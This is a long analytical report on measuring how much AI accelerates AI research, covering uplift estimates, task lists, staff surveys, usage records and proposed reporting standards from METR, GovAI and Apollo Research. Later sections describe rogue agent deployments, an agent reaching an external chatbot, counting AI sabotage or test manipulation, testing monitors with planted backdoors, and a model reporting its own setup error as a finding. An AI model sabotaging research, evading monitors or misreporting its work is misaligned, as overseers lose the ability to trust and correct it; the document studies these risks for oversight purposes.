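uplift = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 2.83

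The answer hardly depends on how easily code can replace the other work, because two effects nearly cancel out. It stays within about 3% of 2.83 for elasticities of substitution between 0.5 and 2. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less time on it as coding gets faster, so producing eight times as much code requires a very large speed-up, which frees many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, they will spend more of their time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough.

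Kwa also uses the eightfold figure as evidence about bottlenecks. Suppose research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding took half of researchers' time. If coding became instant, they could do twice as much of the other work and would need only twice as much code. They actually produced eight times as much. A low elasticity is consistent with that only if AI makes coding more than 23 times faster and researchers now spend less than a sixth of their time on it, which Kwa finds implausible.

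The calculation is much more sensitive to the share of time spent coding. The uplift falls to 2 if that share is a third instead of half, and rises to 4 if it is two-thirds. Kwa chose half because most people he asked thought it reasonable. A frontier company could replace that guess with data.

These estimates assume that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line in 2023, but AI tends to write long code. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when allowed to use AI. Dividing by the central estimate of 1.83 reduces the growth in code from 8 times to 4.4 times, and the uplift to 2.1. Researchers also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Nate Rush, one of the colleagues who disagree, suggests that AI might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of the code might have very little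 value. Under those assumptions, researchers produce 2.7 times as much useful code, and the uplift is 1.6.

Kwa argues convincingly that wordier AI code doesn't explain all of the growth in code per person. At the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, output per person was 2.5 times the old level. It rose to 5.8 and then 8 times that level over the next two quarters, but newer models weren't three times as wordy as their predecessors. The objection about low-value code is harder to dismiss, since people will write more code for trivial reasons as it gets easier to produce. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5.

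### What "four times as productive" could mean

Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The company's technical report on the model also gave a fourfold productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that nobody outside the company could tell what this figure meant.

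Redwood, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes several questions that an employee might have answered:

- How much faster would everyone have to work, at everything from typing to meetings, to match the benefit of AI? Redwood calls this serial labour acceleration.
- How many times more staff of the same quality would the company need to get that benefit? This number is larger, because a team of four people doesn't finish a project in a quarter of the time.
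- How much longer would last week's work have taken without AI? This includes work that people did only because AI made it cheap.

An employee could truthfully answer "one and a half" to the first question and "four" to the last. Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that serial acceleration was about 1.55.

To convert labour into progress, Redwood uses exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. Four times the labour then gives about 2.15 times the research. But Redwood attributes only about two-thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up:

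AI progress = 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

If the uplift were 1.55, as Redwood guesses, instead of four, progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast. Redwood considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, so a true fourfold uplift could make progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast.

The parties disagree most about how much uplift would double the pace of progress. Redwood's formula requires about 5.3 times the labour, and Redwood puts the figure in the AI Futures Project's model at around eight. Anthropic wrote that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, which implies about forty. Redwood is very sceptical of that number, and suspects that Anthropic's staff survey may mostly have captured a general impression. METR (2026) also had doubts about an earlier Anthropic survey, and in May it criticised the company for overlooking the possibility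 that progress could accelerate substantially before full automation.

### Large effects or small ones?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes the best case for large effects by working backwards from the pace of AI progress to the increase in labour needed to explain it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. She starts from METR's finding that the pace has doubled. If the contribution from larger training runs has not sped up, research must be going about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If labour and compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that labour must have risen by a factor of four to nine.

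Cotra also corrects for an effect that the simpler formulas leave out. When research speeds up, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so they need more and more labour to keep the same pace. After several months, the uplift might have to be about tenfold, which she describes as a time warp in which every researcher gets ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold.

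Cotra's argument has an advantage over the others because it starts from how fast the models improved, so it doesn't require estimating the value of a line of code. It also explains why progress might continue to accelerate, since each new model would be better at helping to build the next. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year.

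But her squaring step magnifies any error in METR's estimate. If progress is 2 times as fast, research must be 2.5 times as fast and labour about 6.3 times. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as METR found with all developers' models included, research must be 1.6 times as fast and labour 2.6 times. The labour figure of 2.6 is about what Kwa got from code. Staff reports of a twelvefold uplift are weak support for the 6.3 figure, because "uplift" can mean many things.

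The case for small effects relies on chips and on what benchmarks leave out. AI companies can train models on problems that a computer can mark, so scores on such problems may rise faster than the ability to do messier work. Redwood's guess of 1.55 for labour would have sped up progress only modestly. Ryan Greenblatt, whose model of labour and compute Kwa borrows, expected progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year, according to Mowshowitz.

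METR's results make that position harder to defend. With any exponent in Redwood's range, an uplift of 1.5 would fall far short of doubling the pace. So either the doubling is an overestimate, or something other than AI caused much of it, or the uplift by October was far above 1.5. The third explanation is the most likely only if one trusts evidence that METR saw and the public did not. An acceleration of 1.3 is still possible based on the published figures alone.

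### Bottlenecks move

Amdahl's law also implies that work AI doesn't speed up takes a larger share of the total time, so speeding it up matters more. Suppose people spend 10% of their time on review and AI makes the other 90% ten times faster. Review then takes 53% of the total time. Doubling the speed of review would now make the whole job 36% faster, compared with 5% before AI.

Something like this has happened at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own workforce, found that human attention had become the bottleneck. By August 2026, AI agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

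Output also rose, with engineers saving 5.1 times as many batches of code changes as in December 2025. The 192 engineers who had adopted agents went on to add far more code than the 74 who had not. People deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than human code. The authors acknowledge that engineers did not adopt agents at random times, so some may have started just as a project needed a lot of code. Deletion rates also don't measure whether the surviving code led to better models.

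Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person. Even an infinitely fast model would complete such a session only 1.25 times as fast. This doesn't limit a whole company as strictly, because one person can run many sessions at once, and an idle agent costs much less than an idle researcher. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study doesn't cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

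An engineer or researcher would need 424 hours to read what their agents write in one week, which is more than the 168 hours a week contains. Ten hours of reading would cover about 2% of it. Whether this slows research depends on how much the company wants people to check. The company could remove the bottleneck immediately by having people read less, but they would miss more mistakes.

Managing agents also takes time. The share of employees' interactive Claude sessions devoted to this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%, and reached 29% among infrastructure staff. Technical staff who don't manage people also spent 16% more time in meetings than a year earlier. In the example above, AI cut the job to 19% of its old length. If supervising the AI took another 5% of the old length, the speed-up would fall from 5.3 times to 4.2 times.

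Anthropic has also started to automate the new bottleneck. A Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change to the codebase, and in a retrospective test it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's chat service. One engineer complained that agents make trivial requests sound as urgent as emergencies, and employees have built an agent that sorts other agents' requests. If such tools work, the bottleneck will move again, perhaps to choosing research directions or to the supply of chips.

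### What a task list would need

To forecast acceleration, a task list would need estimates of how many hours people spend on each task and how much faster each task goes with AI. The hours should be measured as they were before AI changed them, and again at regular intervals. The first measurement gives p in Amdahl's law, the share of work that AI speeds up, and later ones would show which tasks have become the bottleneck. Even a rough survey of hours would help, because Kwa's estimate of uplift doubles if coding took two-thirds of researchers' time instead of one-third.

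Hours alone would still be misleading, because some tasks can't start until others finish. If a training run takes five days, automating the analysis can't produce the result before day five. A useful list would record which tasks depend on others and which can run in parallel. Researchers could then find the longest chain of dependent steps between an idea and a better model, and check whether AI had shortened it.

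The task list needs a separate column for compute. For example, an AI system that notices a failed run at three in the morning may save an engineer only ten minutes, but it can save a large cluster hours of wasted work. In the production function, that is a gain in compute, and a list that covered only people's time would leave out nearly all of it. Better judgement about which experiments to run could save compute on a larger scale.

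Even a list with all of this would not show how easily labour can substitute for compute, so the effect of going from mostly to fully automated research would remain unknown. Denain, Kwon and Ho admit that nobody knows which tasks AI would have to automate to start an intelligence explosion. If labour limits research, the decisive tasks may be the ones that take the most hours, such as writing and debugging code. If compute is the limit, the decisive task may be choosing what to run, even though it takes only a few hours a week.

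## What do tests, surveys and usage records add to a task list?

Denain, Kwon and Ho concede in their post for Epoch AI that even with a perfect task list, somebody has to measure how well AI does each task. They suggest surveying AI researchers on how much AI helps them with each task, and sorting a company's records of AI use by task. Several organisations have now published measurements of this kind, and OpenAI has used the June task list.

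### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) describes how the company evaluates its coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own, on the tasks its researchers give them in their daily work. An AI classifier labelled past sessions by whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI then grouped the tasks by how long it estimated they would take a person.

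The company left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, which can change the success rate a lot. Suppose 100 sessions have a clear outcome, 46 of them successes, and another 50 have an uncertain one. The reported success rate would be 46%. If all the uncertain sessions were failures, the true rate would be 31%, and if they were all successes, it would be 64%.

OpenAI updated its method for *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which it published on 18 November. The new figures count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two lengths of task:

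| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. But OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. People who learn which tasks agents are good at will stop delegating the others, and the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. They may also delegate harder work, which would lower the success rate. OpenAI could separate these effects by giving each new model the same sample of tasks from March.

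Completing a task without any intervention is a demanding standard, and counting assisted work could raise the success rate considerably. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. If that were still true in October, when agents completed 35% alone, they would have completed more than 70% in total, with or without help. The real total is probably lower, since newer agents are likely to need less help.

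In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) uses the OpenAI figures to argue that popular forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He compares the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's time horizon. The extrapolated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some gap is unsurprising, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and a way to score the result, while a researcher's request may be vague and depend on information the agent doesn't have. But a 33-fold gap is still hard to explain, and it supports Denain, Kwon and Ho's complaint about forecasting from proxies.

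### What the average hides

OpenAI also broke the results down by kind of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that delivers a model's answers to users.

Going by the descriptions on the June task list, the first kind of work belongs in subcategory 4.1, monitoring runs. The second fits best under Build rather than 4.3, inference reliability engineering, which is about keeping an existing service running. A rater who gave Build a single score would therefore combine serving code with easier programming, and a rater who scored only "engineering" would combine both with monitoring.

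Because these rates are so far apart, the average depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Suppose researchers delegated only these two kinds of work. If monitoring made up 39% of the tasks, agents would succeed 46% of the time overall. If it made up 60%, they would succeed 57% of the time, even with the same success rate on each kind of work.

The 79% may also be less impressive than it looks. Most training runs have no serious fault on a given night, so an agent can often succeed by reporting nothing. If 10 runs in 100 went wrong, an agent that never raised the alarm would be right 90 times. To judge a monitoring agent, a company needs to know both how many faults it catches and how often it raises a false alarm.

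The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 thought monitoring would be one of the easier tasks to automate, and OpenAI's figures fit that. They were unsure about performance engineering, which probably includes much of writing serving code. They generally expected engineering to be automated first. That looks too broad, because some engineering tasks now have far lower success rates than others.

None of these percentages translates directly into an automation rating, which also depends on how closely a company supervises its agents. And a low success rate doesn't make an agent useless. Take a task that would take a person eight hours, and suppose that a failed attempt is worthless. Trying the agent first saves time on average if:

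time to check the result < success rate × 8 hours

The check can take up to 6.3 hours at 79%, but must take less than two hours at 25%. Researchers might sensibly keep having agents write serving code if tests can show within minutes whether it works.

### Epoch AI's own work as a test

Epoch AI has tested AI systems on its own staff's work. Anson Ho, who co-wrote the task list, explained why in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Most benchmarks need automatic grading so that researchers can run them quickly and often, which restricts them to tidy tasks with a definite end. Ho proposed accepting less rigour for more realism by using tasks that people do regularly and having those people judge the results.

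In February, Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks, and AI failed them all. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive economic model as a working website, but many of the model's predictions were wrong. ChatGPT Atlas copied an article into a newsletter but invented the footnotes. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, but after two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, it still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. That article might have earned partial credit on a benchmark, but it was no use to Ho.

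Epoch AI expanded the experiment into the Epoch Automation Reports. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. It gave each model its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

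Staff then graded the work by the standards they would apply to a colleague's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. They stress that a task with a 65% score is still a failed task, because Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision.

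The mistakes were often errors of judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to learn from but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. The leading models did better at well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with those.

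GPT-6 Astra's experiment is a good reason to rate research tasks separately. The agent made a mistake in the design and didn't notice it when it analysed the results. But it had written code that ran, collected results and drawn a conclusion, so a quick look at Build and Run would have suggested success. One of Owen's interviewees had worried about this kind of mistake.

AI that scores 65% could take a long time to start producing acceptable work, but the share of acceptable work could then rise quickly. Suppose a piece of work has to meet 20 requirements and AI has the same chance of meeting each, independently of the others. Raising that chance from 95% to 99% raises the share of attempts that meet all 20 from 36% to 82%. Real mistakes tend to come in groups, so the jump would be less sharp, but an average score is still a poor guide to when people will hand a task over to AI.

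Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks that AI has mastered makes the test more informative but lowers the average score. If the test had a twelfth task on which the leaders scored 100%, and all tasks counted equally, their average would rise from 65% to about 68%.

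People graded the work, so the scores don't depend on an AI judge, which might miss the same mistakes as the model being tested or favour output like its own. OpenAI's success rates could have both problems because they are based on an AI classifier's labels.

These tests cover only part of the June task list. Research design resembles the Design category, and interpreting data resembles Analyze. But none of the 11 tasks involves looking after a large training run, because Epoch AI doesn't build frontier models. Its staff also know what good work looks like at Epoch AI, which may not be what a frontier AI company needs.

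### Asking researchers how much AI helps

A survey can cover tasks that nobody has turned into a test. The usual method is to ask staff how much faster they work with AI, how many hours it saves them, or whether it could replace a colleague. The answers are easy to collect but can be badly wrong. In METR's randomised trial of early 2025, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people still can't observe how long the same task would have taken without AI.

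In May 2026, METR published a review of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had argued in the report that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, posed a very low catastrophic risk through automating research, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions, the framing, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

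Small samples are especially a problem when the important answer is rare. Suppose a company asks 20 researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and they all say no. Even if the 20 are a random sample, up to 14% of the company's researchers could disagree with them, at the 95% confidence level. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. This would hardly matter in a survey of hundreds, but in a group of 20 it could mean reporting that nobody said yes when one person in twenty would have.

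Coarse survey questions can miss gradual change. If the only options are that AI can or can't replace a colleague, the answer may stay at "can't" while AI takes over writing code, then debugging, then monitoring. METR recommended more detailed response options, a larger sample and different framing. The June task list could help because "How much of the debugging did AI do last week?" is easier to answer than a question about a whole job, and a researcher can check the answer against the week's work.

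METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. It also advised Anthropic to report more evidence of other kinds, especially leading indicators of AI progress.

OpenAI asked its staff less directly, through a survey on what they would hypothetically give up to keep their coding agents. Among 101 respondents, the median respondent would trade either 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its computing power for three months of access, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

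If these are the most they would give up, the answers imply a value for uplift. A team that does equally well with agents and only 60% of its people must be getting 1/0.6, or about 1.7 times, as much from each person. The production function used earlier, with exponents of 0.4 for labour and 0.6 for compute, gives an uplift from the other answer:

uplift = (1/0.7)^(0.6/0.4) ≈ 1.7

The agreement is encouraging but partly luck, because those exponents were guesses. If both were 0.5, the compute answer would imply an uplift of 1.4. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody actually gave up colleagues or chips. A team that could choose whom to lose might pick its least productive members, and losing 40% of its people would then reduce its output by less than 40%. Still, people may find it easier to compare agents with colleagues than to imagine their own week without AI. The result is also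 well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported when asked directly, though they work at a different company with different models.

OpenAI's interviews added details that would be hard to capture in numbers. Researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the pre-training of GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. If the accounts are right, AI began contributing to work under Decide or Design between two releases in the same model family, and a survey about hours saved might not have shown this change.

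### What people leave behind in the records

Usage records show what people asked AI to do without relying on their memory. In its September report, OpenAI used Epoch AI's task list to sort the output of its coding agents from January to August 2026. It measured output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. All categories then grew, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total.

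Studying other people's research probably belongs under Analyze, because OpenAI's one-line description of that category includes "external work" along with experiments, models and deployment. The category names alone don't make this clear.

Planning's small share of tokens is weak evidence that researchers plan without AI. Advice to drop a project can take fifty tokens, but if a researcher follows it, it may matter more than rewriting a large program, which can take hundreds of thousands. Counting sessions instead of tokens would measure planning's share more fairly, and counting the human hours each session replaced would be better still.

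Spending has similar problems. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI says such increases can have several causes, including more activity, a move to more expensive models, and changes in how the models and the software around them behave. A researcher who changed nothing except to switch to a model at twice the price would appear to have doubled their use of AI.

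OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* instead measures the size of the tasks people request. By May 2026, 70.2% of users had made at least one request for work that OpenAI estimated would take a person more than an hour. But this share rises as people make more requests, even if the requests don't get longer. If 5% of requests are long, someone who makes ten has a 40% chance of including a long one, and someone who makes fifty has a 92% chance. Measuring the share of requests that are long would avoid this problem.

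Some of the best evidence comes from records of what people have stopped doing. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions have moved. This measure doesn't rely on researchers' estimates, and AI agents can't inflate it by producing more text. However, it covers only one kind of work and doesn't show whether the agents' answers were any good.

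### Sorting conversations while protecting privacy

A company that analyses what people type to an AI system handles confidential material. Denain, Kwon and Ho point to Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having analysts read their conversations. In Clio, a model briefly summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, a model gives each group a title and description, and the system discards groups that come from too few people. Analysts then see groups such as "debugging training code" and their sizes.

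Clio forms its groups from the conversations themselves, so it can reveal activities that no list contains. Measuring the tasks on an existing list requires a model to match each conversation to one of them, and any new activity ends up in the nearest category or under "other". A company could do both, and consider adding any large group that matches no listed task to the next version of the list.

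Discarding small groups to protect privacy also discards records of rare work. At a frontier AI company, perhaps five people decide which ideas go into the next big training run. Their conversations about that decision might never form a group large enough to keep, although forecasters would learn more from them than from another thousand debugging sessions. OpenAI's September graph of success rates has a similar limitation because it omits points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

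The largest study of this kind in science is *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They started with about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini models, drawn from Google's chatbot, its search engine's AI mode and its service for programmers. They sorted these using MIT FutureTech's detailed taxonomy of tasks across the subfields of science.

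Most of what people ask Gemini is unrelated to research, so the team first had to find the research requests. One classifier removed education and everything unrelated to work. A filter then kept the occupations where research is concentrated, and a second classifier picked out the scientific work, since many people in those occupations aren't scientists.

A single classifier would probably have let through too many non-scientific interactions. Suppose 2% of 15 million interactions, or 300,000, are scientific. If a classifier finds all of them but also wrongly accepts 1% of the rest, it adds 147,000 non-scientific interactions, about a third of the result. AI research at a frontier company is easier to isolate, because the company knows who its researchers are.

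Codreanu and colleagues also compiled an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, such as those that predict the structure of proteins, and surveyed more than 600 scientists. In the survey, scientists reported using specialised models about as much as coding assistants. They used general models for coding, analysis and writing, and specialised models for prediction, classification and generating data. The Gemini records alone would have missed most of the work done with specialised models. Usage records at frontier AI companies may have a similar gap if researchers there use several internal tools. OpenAI says its figures cover most but not all use of coding agents.

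On average, the scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. If they work 40 hours a week, they do what would have taken about 47 hours without AI, an uplift of about 1.2. They also reported spending substantial time checking AI's output and having more untested hypotheses than before. The usage records could show that scientists ask AI for ideas and code, but a survey was needed to learn that more of those ideas were going untested.

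### Which measure for which task?

Tests, surveys and usage records have such different weaknesses that a company would get more from combining them than from perfecting one.

| | Coverage | Objectivity | Cost | Openness to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on real work | Tasks that somebody has prepared and can grade | Fairly high, if graders agree on the standard | High | Outsiders can test released models on their own work |
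| Surveys | Any task that people can describe | Low, especially for hypothetical questions | Low | Outsiders can run them if staff are free to answer |
| Usage records | Work that passes through the AI system | High for what people asked, lower for whether it succeeded | Low once the software exists | Only the company has the data |

Hand-graded tests for the whole June list would take a lot of work. With one test for each of sixty tasks, six models would produce 360 pieces of work. At two hours each, grading them would take 720 hours, or 18 working weeks for one person, and the company would have to repeat the grading for every new generation of models. It would also have to keep replacing tests that had become too easy.

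Usage records could reduce the amount of grading people have to do. A company could use them to find the tasks that take up most of its researchers' time, then have people grade only a random sample of those tasks. The tests would then change with the work, and the company could use the human grades to judge how far to trust an AI classifier on everything else.

This would work well for writing code and monitoring runs, but badly for deciding what to study, which leaves few records and has no known correct answers to check against. For such tasks, companies depend mostly on surveys and interviews. They could do better by having researchers and an AI system each predict the results of planned experiments. The company would not have to pay for extra training, and after a few hundred experiments it would know whose predictions were more accurate.

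## Could AI companies report automation on one common scale?

Denain, Kwon and Ho hope their list will give researchers a common vocabulary. In their post for Epoch AI, they suggest that developers use it to summarise where AI does and doesn't help with research. These summaries would appear in model cards, the documents companies publish about a model's abilities and risks. They also think the list could standardise information from different sources, and give METR's Frontier Risk Report as an example.

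### What METR collected from four companies

METR published that report in May 2026 after studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One concern was a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report March – June* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation.

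Some of the evidence came from six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. The companies also told METR how they used agents internally and monitored them, and described incidents in which agents had misbehaved.

METR could run the same benchmark on every model, but it relied on the companies to describe how they used AI internally. Those descriptions are hard to compare unless the companies use the same terms. For example, if one company reports that agents do "most engineering" and another that they handle "routine operations", both might mean that agents look after the computing clusters, or the first might mean only that agents write code.

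The difference matters for rogue deployments, because whoever runs a cluster is best placed to notice an unauthorized job. If both companies rated subcategory 4.2 of the June list, hardware infrastructure operations, METR could see which one still had people doing that work. A single rating for all engineering wouldn't be enough. METR found that agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but were significantly weaker at strategic judgement.

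### What the companies publish now

The companies publicly report different quantities. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research collected most of the Anthropic and OpenAI figures below. The Google figure comes from an Alphabet earnings call cited in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

| Company | Figure | Unit |
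|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% led by AI, August 2026 | Share of AI research work |
| Anthropic | More than 90% written by Claude, November 2026 | Share of code merged into the company's codebase |
| OpenAI | 46% completed unaided, October 2026 | Share of two-to-four-hour tasks given to agents |
| OpenAI | 5.7, November 2026 | Agent workdays per human workday in research |
| Google | 50% generated by AI, early 2026 | Share of new code |

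Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% are not directly comparable, because OpenAI counts only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. If researchers delegate half of their tasks, agents complete 23% of all tasks unaided, and if they delegate a fifth, agents complete 9%. The companies also treat human help differently. A task in which a researcher corrected the agent once could count as led by AI at Anthropic, but not as completed unaided at OpenAI.

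Even the two figures for code measure different things. Google's covers new code across the whole company, including products such as maps, phones and search, and is about nine months older than Anthropic's. OpenAI's 5.7 agent workdays are hard to compare with the 19 agent hours per human hour in Anthropic's research organisation, because an "agent workday" could mean eight hours of running time or as much work as a person does in a day, which a fast agent might finish in twenty minutes.

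Anthropic has adopted the June proposal's six levels but uses its own task categories, while OpenAI has adopted the proposal's task categories but reports success rates instead of levels. Each could adopt the other part fairly easily. Anthropic could assign its 378 specific entries to the six categories of the June list, and OpenAI could have its classifier record how closely people directed each task.

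A common scale for tasks would still not match the thresholds in the companies' safety policies, which Chan and colleagues compared in March. Anthropic's threshold was based on acceleration, and would be met if two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace happened in one. OpenAI's was based on uplift, and would be met if a model helped as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's covered models that could significantly accelerate AI development. There is no agreed formula for converting the share of tasks that AI leads into any of these measures, and estimates of the uplift needed to double the pace of progress range from about five to forty.

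### GovAI's fourteen metrics

Joe Kwon, one of the task list's authors, also co-wrote the GovAI paper. It proposes fourteen metrics in four groups, according to how a company would collect them:

- Experimental metrics come from tests of AI on research tasks, alone or alongside people, and from tests of whether the company's safeguards would catch an AI system told to sabotage its research.
- Survey metrics come from asking staff how much AI helps with each kind of task and what part it plays in major decisions.
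- Operational metrics come from daily work, such as how researchers spend their time and how often AI output turns out to be faulty.
- Organisational metrics come from budgets, staff records and policies, including lists of what AI may do without approval.

The metrics cover the extent of automation, the pace of AI progress, and oversight. Chan and colleagues want to track the gap between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow this gap by giving researchers more time to check work, or widen it by producing more work than they can check.

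The June list could supply the categories for a survey or a time diary. It can't supply the capital share, which is the percentage of research spending that goes on computing power:

capital share = research computing costs ÷ total research spending × 100

If a company spends $4 billion on computing for research and $1 billion on staff and everything else, its capital share is 80%. If computing costs rise to $9 billion and the rest stays the same, the share rises to 90%. This is easy to calculate because accountants already record both numbers, and it doesn't require judging whether AI "led" any of the work. But the share could have risen because the company used agents instead of hiring, or only because it trained a bigger model, so Chan and colleagues suggest also tracking how much computing power goes to internal agents, training and customers.

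A task list also can't show how many mistakes get through. Chan and colleagues propose randomly sampling AI's output, such as code changes and analyses of experiments, and recording who reviewed each item and any defects found later. Suppose people closely reviewed 200 code changes and 4 later proved faulty, while they glanced at another 800 and 40 proved faulty. The defect rates are 2% and 5%, although both sets might have the same automation rating. Close review probably helped, but the comparison could understate its value if people reserve it for the riskiest changes.

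A third gap is attempts by AI to subvert the research. A company would count cases in which an AI system sabotaged an experiment, hid misbehaviour or manipulated a test, and record how it detected each one. A rising count could mean worse behaviour or better detection. A count of zero is also ambiguous, since the company may have missed some cases.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics are lagging indicators, which show automation only after it has happened. Once a worrying trend appears in spending or headcount, there may be little time left to respond.

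### Apollo Research's minimum standard

Most of these metrics require data that only the companies have. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026, recommended better access to indicators of automation. In November, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed getting that access through a minimum reporting standard. A task force set up by a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), would write the standard quickly.

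The proposed standard divides the transfer of research to AI, or "Handoff", into execution, review and decision-making. Execution is the research work itself, such as writing code and filtering training data. Review means watching agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their work. Decision-making includes setting research directions and authorising steps that would be expensive or hard to reverse, such as releasing a model. Companies have already handed over most of the execution, so the standard concentrates on review and decision-making.

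How much people review is a poor measure of whether the review works. Pistillo and colleagues infer that OpenAI's monitors pass 0.001% to 0.01% of agents' coding sessions to people, at least ten times their estimate for Anthropic. But if the monitors were excellent, people could safely read very few sessions, and even people who read many could miss an important one.

They therefore suggest planting known flaws in agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security similarly adds fake images of weapons to screeners' X-ray displays. If 14 of 200 planted flaws got through, the miss rate would be 7%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 11%.

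Planting flaws is the best of the proposed measures because the tester knows where the flaws are, so nobody has to interpret an ambiguous record. Companies would need to draw on a common set of flaws, since a company that planted only obvious ones would look safer. Reviewers may be more alert when they suspect a test. Apollo Research already tests Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI monitors this way, so it knows the method well, but it might also gain business if a standard required such tests.

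Another measure is how long people take to stop a problem. When an OpenAI agent found a way to reach an external chatbot, a monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to end the run. Faster detection would have saved at most 15 minutes. A surge of alerts could cause much longer delays. At Anthropic's reported pace of about 50 human reviews a week, 5,000 flags would take 100 weeks to clear, although the company could presumably assign more reviewers.

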